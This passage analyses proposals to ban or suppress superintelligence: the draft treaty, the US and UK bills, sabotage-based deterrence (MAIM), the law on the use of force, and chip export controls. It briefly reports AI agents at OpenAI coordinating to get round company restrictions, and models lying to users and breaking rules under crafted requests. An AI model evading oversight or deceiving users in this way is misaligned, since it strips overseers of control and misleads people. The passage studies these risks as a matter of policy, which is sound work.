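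The treaty would therefore restrict research into general-purpose training methods that make AI systems much more capable or reduce the computation required. It would also restrict research into methods for spreading training over many unmonitored sites, and work on faster chips or better ways of making them. An international office would divide this research into a controlled category, which governments would have to monitor, and a prohibited category, which nobody could fund, publish or teach.

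The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 sets a precedent by treating information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. The precedent is uncertain because the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the law is compatible with freedom of speech. A case in 1979 might have led to a ruling, but the government dropped it.

To check that research had stopped, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the restricted work or who do closely related work. They would track where those people are employed and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to do something else, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse these broad powers.

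Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Intelligence services could plausibly follow that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. The treaty's controls are much more convincing for projects that need thousands of chips than for a new approach that needs far fewer.

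Research on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend, could continue during the ban. It would need to continue if Gan is right that a delay helps mainly by giving safety research time to advance. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, which the treaty would prevent anyone from building. Researchers might solve the problems of weaker models during the ban and still not know whether their solutions work on stronger ones.

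### How the ban would end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a multi-year record of solving the problems they set themselves, and experts would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls against misuse and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

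These conditions are a more detailed version of those in the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people have signed. One condition in the statement is a "broad scientific consensus" on safety, but it doesn't specify how to establish that one exists. Under the treaty, the United States and China would in practice make the decision, because both would have to agree to any lasting change in the limits. This requirement would protect the ban from short-term pressure, but it would also let one sceptical government keep the ban in place long after most scientists thought it unnecessary.

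A country could leave after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters. If it refused and went on to build forbidden systems, the other members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force.

The treaty's breakout time, the time a party that abandons it would need to build the forbidden system, might be short because the chips would still exist. If the coalition closed the chip factories and destroyed existing AI chips, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because it would take away AI services people already use, and they think good monitoring can make up for the shorter warning. Its success would depend on how quickly other governments acted, because they would have only weeks or months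 to decide on drastic measures.

No government is ready to sign such a treaty. Scher and colleagues propose starting with joint declarations, a secure line between American and Chinese officials, and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would then test verification methods on each other before accepting any limits. Arms control often developed this way, but it takes time, and Scher and colleagues warn that a ban gets harder to verify with every year of delay.

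### The American and British bills

A country can pass its own ban without waiting for a treaty. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to develop or deploy superintelligence. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

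The sponsors have described the banned systems in different ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition would have banned AGI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on the same day, refers instead to systems that "surpass" human intelligence.

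Press reports on the bill that the sponsors introduced three weeks later agree that a system has to exceed human abilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) both use that wording, and Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. On these accounts, the permanent ban would not cover an AI that merely matches people, but it would cover any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

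The difference between matching and exceeding human abilities may be small in practice. AI abilities are uneven, so a system could beat people at most tasks while failing at some that a child can do. Such a system would be a superintelligence under the bill but not an AGI in the usual sense. A court would also have to decide whether to compare it with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

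According to Roll Call, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for regulators to watch. If these characteristics trigger a ban, the bill could reach much further than its title suggests, because Scher and colleagues cite evidence that models were already lying to their users in 2025.

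The bill would treat other advanced systems differently. Work on any system trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more would stop at once, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before a public release. The bill would therefore suppress superintelligence and selectively curb all other systems above the threshold. The pause could last a long time, because a Congress that disliked the new department could keep it from ever being fully staffed by delaying its funding.

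The 10²⁵ threshold is ten times the treaty's upper limit, and it would lose its effect in the same way. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in about two years a developer could stay just under the threshold and achieve abilities that require ten times as much computation today. If it falls sixfold a year, this would take about fifteen months. The department would have to keep lowering the threshold or restrict research as well.

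People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such penalties should deter more than the fines in Han and colleagues' models, where the prize for winning was so large that fines did not stop unsafe teams.

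Sanders and Casar argue that companies have already lost control of their systems. They cite an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got access to the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also argue that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken no meaningful steps to keep the promise each made to stop or pause development if its technology became too dangerous.

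A ban in one country would have a limited effect. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of American policy and support it with export controls. It might also make an American offer more credible, because China would have less reason to suspect that the United States wanted only others to stop.

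Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach". Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on far milder rules. President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, and the week the bill was introduced he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

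The British bill has even less chance of changing what the leading developers do. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, drafted Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual member rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, as the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. The bill is meant to prevent superintelligence in Britain and beyond, but most of the companies that might build one are in the United States and China. The bill's main use is probably to get Parliament to discuss the subject.

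### Why advocates reject selective rules

Advocates of a ban argue that people can learn from most accidents, even terrible ones, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control might leave no survivors. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Governments already take strict precautions against nuclear power accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Scher and colleagues argue that if a 10% chance of killing everyone is even roughly right, no government should accept it.

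Selective rules could deal with this danger if regulators could recognise a dangerous project in time and knew what to demand of it, but advocates of a ban doubt both. A model's behaviour and abilities emerge from training, and nobody can reliably predict them beforehand, so a regulator who waits for test results may discover the danger only after the dangerous system exists. Regulators also cannot write safety conditions into a licence when no expert knows which conditions would make a superintelligence safe. In 2025 developers still could not stop their models from lying to users, or from breaking their rules in response to cleverly worded requests. Advocates see little reason to expect the same companies to solve much harder problems under competitive pressure.

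Scher and colleagues also reject waiting until the danger is clearer. Nobody knows at what point AI becomes too dangerous, and in the meantime chips spread and governments may build secret data centres. Better defences might come too late, since attackers could use AI to break into power grids before the operators had repaired the weaknesses. Some companies hope that early AGIs will do the alignment research, but this would mean relying on systems that may not be aligned themselves. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but Scher and colleagues prefer a treaty that can last for decades, because governments can end it early if the problem turns out to be easier than expected.

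This is a strong argument against a licensing system that approves most applicants. It is weaker against a very strict one, because a regulator who can't tell whether a project is safe could refuse the licence. The treaty's officials would also have to make difficult judgements about which research brings superintelligence closer and which training methods are harmless, even though the treaty's advocates doubt that regulators can make such distinctions.

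Advocates can reply that forbidding a harmless project deprives people of its benefits for some years, whereas approving a dangerous one may be a mistake that nobody can correct. How far this justifies a ban depends on the probability of disaster, and the available estimates are opinions, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate an accident rate. If the probability is 10%, the case for giving up large benefits is very strong. Someone who puts it at one in a million could reasonably think that the medical and economic benefits of continuing outweigh the risk.

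The comparison also has to include the chance that a ban fails. If careful developers obeyed the ban and a secret project did not, the people most willing to break the rules would be the first to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to weigh that danger against that of abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves.

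## Enforcing a ban with sanctions, sabotage and military force

Governments that want a worldwide ban must decide how to respond to a country that refuses to join, or that joins and cheats. They can protest, impose sanctions, withhold chips, covertly disrupt the country's AGI projects or bomb its data centres. The harsher steps may stop a project faster, but they are more likely to start a war.

### From diplomatic pressure to air strikes

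Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government that suspects another member of cheating would first notify that member. The suspect would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. The treaty against chemical weapons allows ten days, which Scher and colleagues thought too slow for AI. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the treaty calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military attacks.

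Except in emergencies, governments would have to try milder measures before attacking. The treaty lists trade restrictions, limits on access to assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Countries outside the treaty would already be unable to buy AI chips from the coalition.

Sanctions can work, but slowly. Scher and colleagues give the example of Iran, which accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions. The Security Council had imposed the first sanctions in 2006. Similar pressure might persuade a government that is still collecting chips, but it would hardly stop one that already has enough to finish a prohibited training run within hours.

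For such cases, Article XII of the treaty allows cyber operations, the seizure of chips, and military attacks on hardware and facilities. Its justification is that "self-defense may require pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence. A member would need credible evidence that someone was building a superintelligence or was about to start, and any response would have to be necessary and proportionate. The target could be a country that never signed. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was attacking, why, and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The *Article XII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a ban, is almost identical.

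Any member could decide on its own to attack, and the Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards. If the Council had to reach a consensus, as it does on inspections, the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. Members would also promise not to retaliate against a "measured" action, but a government whose data centre had been bombed would probably not agree that the attack was measured.

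Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Scher and colleagues work, proposed a worldwide moratorium on large training runs in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, an essay that *Time* published in March 2023. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange".

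Some readers thought Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons against countries that refused to sign. He replied that he meant conventional strikes, and that governments should carry them out even if the target threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. His position follows from his belief that a sufficiently powerful AI, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance of that at 1% would find the same risk of nuclear war much harder to accept.

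Yudkowsky wants governments to announce in advance what they would fight over, because he thinks uncertainty about this helped cause both world wars. Scher and colleagues agree that the threat should be explicit. They think a clear threat is more effective, and that putting it in writing lets negotiators add rules against its misuse.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that could begin without a treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

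*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning in a reply to critics. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, other countries would be in danger too. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expects this threat has less reason to start. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down instead of making them hurry, as a race does.

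Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat to disable a project before it is finished. MAIM's threat can therefore work even if the target would never identify the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja would reserve the most severe threats for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Ordinary AI services could continue, so MAIM's choice of targets is closer to selective curbing than to a ban on the whole field.

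*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two conditions for stability. Each side must be able to see enough of what the other is doing, and each must be able to sabotage it. Governments could improve both. Hendrycks and Khoja also want rivals to discuss which activities would provoke a response, agree on a ladder of increasingly severe measures, and accept inspections. They would discourage governments from protecting their AI projects so heavily that others took it as a step towards war. The original proposal also called for data centres in rural areas, where an attack would put fewer civilians at risk. Governments would therefore have to leave some of their most valuable facilities open to attack, which may be hard to explain to voters and shareholders.

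Hendrycks and Khoja deny that they are calling for aggression. They argue that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and that MAIM would make those threats more orderly. In their view, a country that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressor, and a rival that threatens its project is defending itself. But they also endorse sabotage in some cases, writing that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a rival state had a huge number of AIs designing the next generation on their own.

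### Objections to mutual sabotage

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, doubt that even a credible threat would deter a determined rival, because the rival would lose its project whether it gave it up or carried on until someone sabotaged it, and so may as well carry on.

Let V be the value of succeeding, q the probability that sabotage stops the project, and D any damage beyond the loss of the project itself. Stopping is worth 0, and continuing is worth (1 − q)V − qD. If D is 0, continuing is better whenever sabotage might fail. If sabotage works 90% of the time, D has to be more than a ninth of V to deter the project, and if it works half the time, D has to be more than V. A government that believes superintelligence would let it dominate the world will put V very high. Sabotage that only delays the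 project would then do little to deter it, and threats severe enough to deter it would be much more dangerous to carry out.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country that won't stop. The country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused to negotiate, others would learn that it was hostile. These are real benefits, but supporters of a ban need the project to stop altogether.

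Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about when governments should act. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues that an intelligence recursion could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They also say that a threat can work without an exact red line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no enemy has shut down the US power grid.

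That comparison probably makes MAIM look better than it is. A blackout is obvious once it happens, but a government may be unable to see how much of a foreign company's research is done by AI systems. Companies are also handing over that work gradually, so the recursion may have no clear starting point.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would struggle to observe one another well enough. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost much less than its American competitors. At least a dozen American laboratories were building advanced models at the time, some at several sites. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent who monitors a rival's progress may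 steal its methods, and a government that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information.

A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence services would raise the alarm in 90% of cases where it is and 10% of cases where it isn't. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%, and the chance of a false one is 0.98 × 0.1, or 9.8%. Only about 16% of alarms would therefore be correct. But a government that considers foreign domination ten times as bad as the war an attack might cause would want to attack whenever the chance of a real threat was above 10%, so it would act on these alarms even though most of them would be false.

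*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes the broader claim that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium. A small game shows how this could happen. A developer secretly decides whether to race, and its rival decides whether to attack without knowing the developer's choice. The rival prefers to attack if the developer races and to stay peaceful if it holds back. The developer prefers to race unless it expects an attack, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. The game does have an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random, but then some secret projects go ahead and the rival attacks some harmless ones. The problem disappears if the rival can see what the developer is doing before it decides, because it can then choose to attack only if the developer races.

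Inspections and other forms of verification are therefore essential to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and hope that deterrence will lead to verification. They think governments will be slow to admit inspectors without a strong reason, and that the fear of sabotage could provide one. This may be right in the long run, but the early years would be the most dangerous, because governments would already be threatening each other's projects while still knowing little about them.

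Poor information also encourages governments to strike early. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side fears that the other is about to attack and so decides to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that such pressures exist, and suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They blame the race to superintelligence for this, and argue that agreed steps and better communication would reduce the danger. They are right that governments could panic even without a doctrine of sabotage. But if both sides have prepared attacks on each other's data centres, a false alarm is more likely to lead to an attack.

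Researchers also disagree about whether governments could carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say that developers can't easily protect the largest data centres by putting them underground, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years. But Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

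*Against racing to AGI* expects better security to make covert sabotage harder. If projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable". A missile strike on American or Chinese soil would leave both governments very little room to avoid a war, whereas a cyberattack can be small, reversible and deniable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others, since the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a small lead into a large one.

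### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Nobody has tested a policy of sabotaging a superintelligence project. The closest evidence comes from attempts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Yudkowsky cites the attack as a precedent, and argues that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. However, *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), a historical study by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, found that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, and forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite much inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme.

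Covert sabotage has had more modest effects. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. The operation didn't start a war, which counts in favour of covert methods, but it caused only a limited delay.

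Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later, partly to disable the underground plant at Fordow. The strikes showed that conventional weapons can reach heavily protected sites, at least in a country with weak air defences. But Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors the following month, which made what remained of the damaged programme harder to monitor. Force and inspections also proved hard to combine in Iraq. American and British aircraft bombed the country in 1998 after it had obstructed UN inspectors, who did not return for four years.

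In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled data on all known nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000 and tested statistically when other states attacked them or seriously considered doing so. Attacks were more likely when the two countries had already fought each other or had widely different foreign policy interests, and when the country with the programme was highly autocratic. The results help explain which countries become targets, but they can't show whether attacks prevent proliferation.

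They do suggest that governments would find it easier to attack an enemy's AI project than an equally dangerous one in a friendly country. A coalition that enforced a ban this way would look biased, and a hostile state would have more reason to build in secret. Powerful countries have also tended to escape attack. American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither country attacked.

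AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that matter for both sides of the argument. Advanced chips come from very few factories, so a country that lost its chips might need years to replace them. But a trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another country within hours, so an attack on the data centre would have to come before training finished. Osirak was a single reactor in a country without nuclear weapons, while the leading AI companies have many data centres and are based mostly in two nuclear powers. Many of those data centres also serve ordinary customers, who would lose service in an attack.

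The nuclear cases therefore give more support to strikes against a small country that starts late and depends on foreign chips than to strikes against the United States or China. Braut-Hegghammer's findings suggest that even after striking a small country, a coalition would need to send inspectors. Otherwise, a previously undecided government might respond by starting a secret project.

### What the UN Charter allows

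Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter itself makes two main exceptions.

The UN Security Council decides whether there is a threat to peace (Article 39 of the UN Charter). It can call for temporary measures while it considers what to do (Article 40), order sanctions (Article 41), and approve military action if sanctions would be inadequate (Article 42). The Council could in principle declare an attempt to build superintelligence a threat to peace. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so any of them could block the Council from authorising an attack on itself.

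Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. The traditional test, from a dispute between the United States and Britain over a raid in 1837, requires the need for force to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Attacking a data centre because it might produce a dangerous system in several months would probably fail this test. Scher and colleagues base their Protective Actions on Article 51 and argue that the speed and scale of the threat could justify acting early. That would stretch the law well beyond its usual meaning.

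| Step | When a government may take it |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic protest | At any time |
| Its own sanctions and export controls | Usually, unless a trade agreement or other treaty forbids them |
| Sanctions that bind every UN member | When the Security Council orders them under Article 41 |
| Covert disruption | Disputed, though an operation that destroys equipment may count as a use of force |
| Air strikes | With approval under Article 42 or in self-defence under Article 51 |

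A country that joined the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have accepted the possibility of an attack in advance, which might strengthen the attacker's legal case. But the UN Charter takes priority over any treaty that conflicts with it, and a country that never joined would not have accepted that possibility. A commenter on *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member unless the non-member attacks first. The commenter thought Israel was right to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor but broke international law by doing so. The Security Council unanimously condemned that attack in 1981 as a violation of the Charter. Yudkowsky accepts that an alliance prepared to strike countries outside its agreement would be extraordinary.

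MAIM has a similar problem even before anyone attacks, because Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force. Governments sometimes use force without a sound legal basis, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary to protect itself. But if most countries consider an attack illegal, the coalition could lose the cooperation it needs for inspections and sanctions.

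### Why advocates of a ban reject private violence

Yudkowsky argues that even if governments may bomb a data centre to prevent a catastrophe, individuals who fear that catastrophe have no right to attack AI companies. He accepts that every law ultimately depends on force, since people who defy it can go to prison, and he thinks advocates should be honest about that. But he distinguishes lawful force, which a state uses under known rules, from unlawful force. Opposing a city council's planning rules, for example, doesn't give a person the right to shoot a councillor. He also worries that critics who describe a call for a treaty as a call for violence blur this distinction and may encourage real terrorism.

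The limits in Article XII also depend on states. An individual attacker has no intelligence service to check the evidence, no authority to negotiate with the target, and no council to review the attack. Private violence would also fail to stop the research, because only governments can stop every developer at once. An attack might delay one company, but its competitors would continue, and the company attacked would have good reason to work in greater secrecy.

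Research on protest movements also counts against violence. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Those campaigns tried to overthrow governments or win independence, so the figures may not apply to a campaign for an AI treaty, but they don't support the idea that violence would work better.

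In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. It expelled him and warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers.

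## What suppression would cost and where research would go

A ban could do harm even without military strikes to enforce it. Research might move to people who care less about safety. Computing power and knowledge might build up until the ban failed and someone used them all at once. The world would lose some benefits of AI or wait longer for them, and safety researchers would not have the advanced systems they want to study.

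### Research that moves or goes into hiding

In an online forum debate, *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, one participant predicted that researchers who thought a ban stupid would move to a country that had refused to sign it, or that a secret military laboratory would build AGI. Another pointed out that secrecy leaves fewer outsiders able to warn a team that its plan has a fatal flaw. Careful teams may find such flaws themselves and hold back, which leaves the least careful team ahead. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) predicts that a Western ban would give China a monopoly, and raises the possibility of North Korea, terrorists and drug cartels working from leaked code.

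The usual reply is that a ban has to cover every country, which answers the point about China if China takes part. Cartels are also an unlikely threat while advanced training needs thousands of specialised chips. The more serious worry is that a government might sign the treaty and cheat, perhaps in secret data centres. Scher and colleagues fear such centres, though in 2025 they thought large ones probably did not exist yet.

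The Soviet Union cheated for years on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, as Hughes pointed out. The treaty took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Eleven months earlier the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. Western governments learned how big the programme was only in 1989, when the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described something ten times as large as they had suspected. *Nuclear blindness*, a history of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, reports that the United States and Britain were still challenging Russia about it in 1993.

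The Biological Weapons Convention made cheating easy because it has no verification measures, as *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control* explains. Negotiators later drafted a protocol to add some, but the United States withdrew its support in 2001. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* reports that American officials thought inspections would give the false impression that an international body could verify such a programme, since the same materials are used in both medicine and weapons.

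Advocates of an AI ban can therefore blame the lack of inspectors rather than the ban. They can add that a large data centre is much easier to find than a laboratory that works with bacteria. But research on better algorithms may be as hard to find as research on bacteria, so the Soviet case is a serious warning about the part of the draft treaty that restricts research.

Scientists have also paused research voluntarily. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules, stricter for more dangerous experiments. The delay was short, and by 1982 American patients could buy insulin made with the technique.

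However, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* reports that the Soviet Union had started FERMENT, a weapons programme based on recombinant DNA, even before the Asilomar conference. In 1980 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that it covered weapons made this way, but the Soviet work continued. The pause succeeded among scientists who published their results and cared what their colleagues thought. It also resembled selective curbing more than suppression, because it covered only particular experiments and ended in graded rules.

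Human reproductive cloning is a better example of a lasting ban. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018. Dozens of countries have outlawed cloning people, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Laws and moral disapproval seem to have been enough, without sabotage or air strikes, even though some countries never passed a ban.

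But few people want a cloned child, cloning often produces sick or dead animals, and no army gains anything from it. Governments could also ban human cloning while leaving most related biology legal. AGI could bring enormous profits and military power, so a government would have far stronger reasons to cheat on a ban.

### What chip controls have done to Chinese laboratories

None of these bans depended on withholding a scarce input. AI developers need advanced chips, and the United States has restricted China's access to them since October 2022. The controls are meant to preserve an American lead, so they are only a partial test of suppression, but they show how a determined country responds when a rival tries to hold it back.

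Chinese companies partly adapted to the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the controls. China also developed its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, though he wants to sell more chips to China and so has an interest in describing the controls as a failure. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share was about 40% in 2025 and would fall to around 8% in 2026, while Huawei's would rise to about 50%. In June 2026, analysts said Chinese companies still relied on Nvidia chips to train their most advanced models.

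Some of those chips reached Chinese companies through smugglers. Others stayed in foreign data centres, where Chinese customers could legally rent them over the internet (China Money Network, *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). In July 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of obtaining servers with banned chips and using more of them in Thailand, probably to train its models (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In November, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026).

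The United States then moved to restrict foreign rentals. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned customers.

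"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,824 at its 16-bit speed, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for their treaty, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The limit is therefore low for a company that wants to compete with the American leaders but much too high for a ban.

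The rule had effects within days. Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed the planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model, which the rule could delay until 2027.

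Z.AI was held back by a shortage of chips and also because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, partly to make up for the shortage of chips. Secret projects could also use distillation under a worldwide ban that left existing models in use, though it probably helps developers catch up more than it helps them get ahead.

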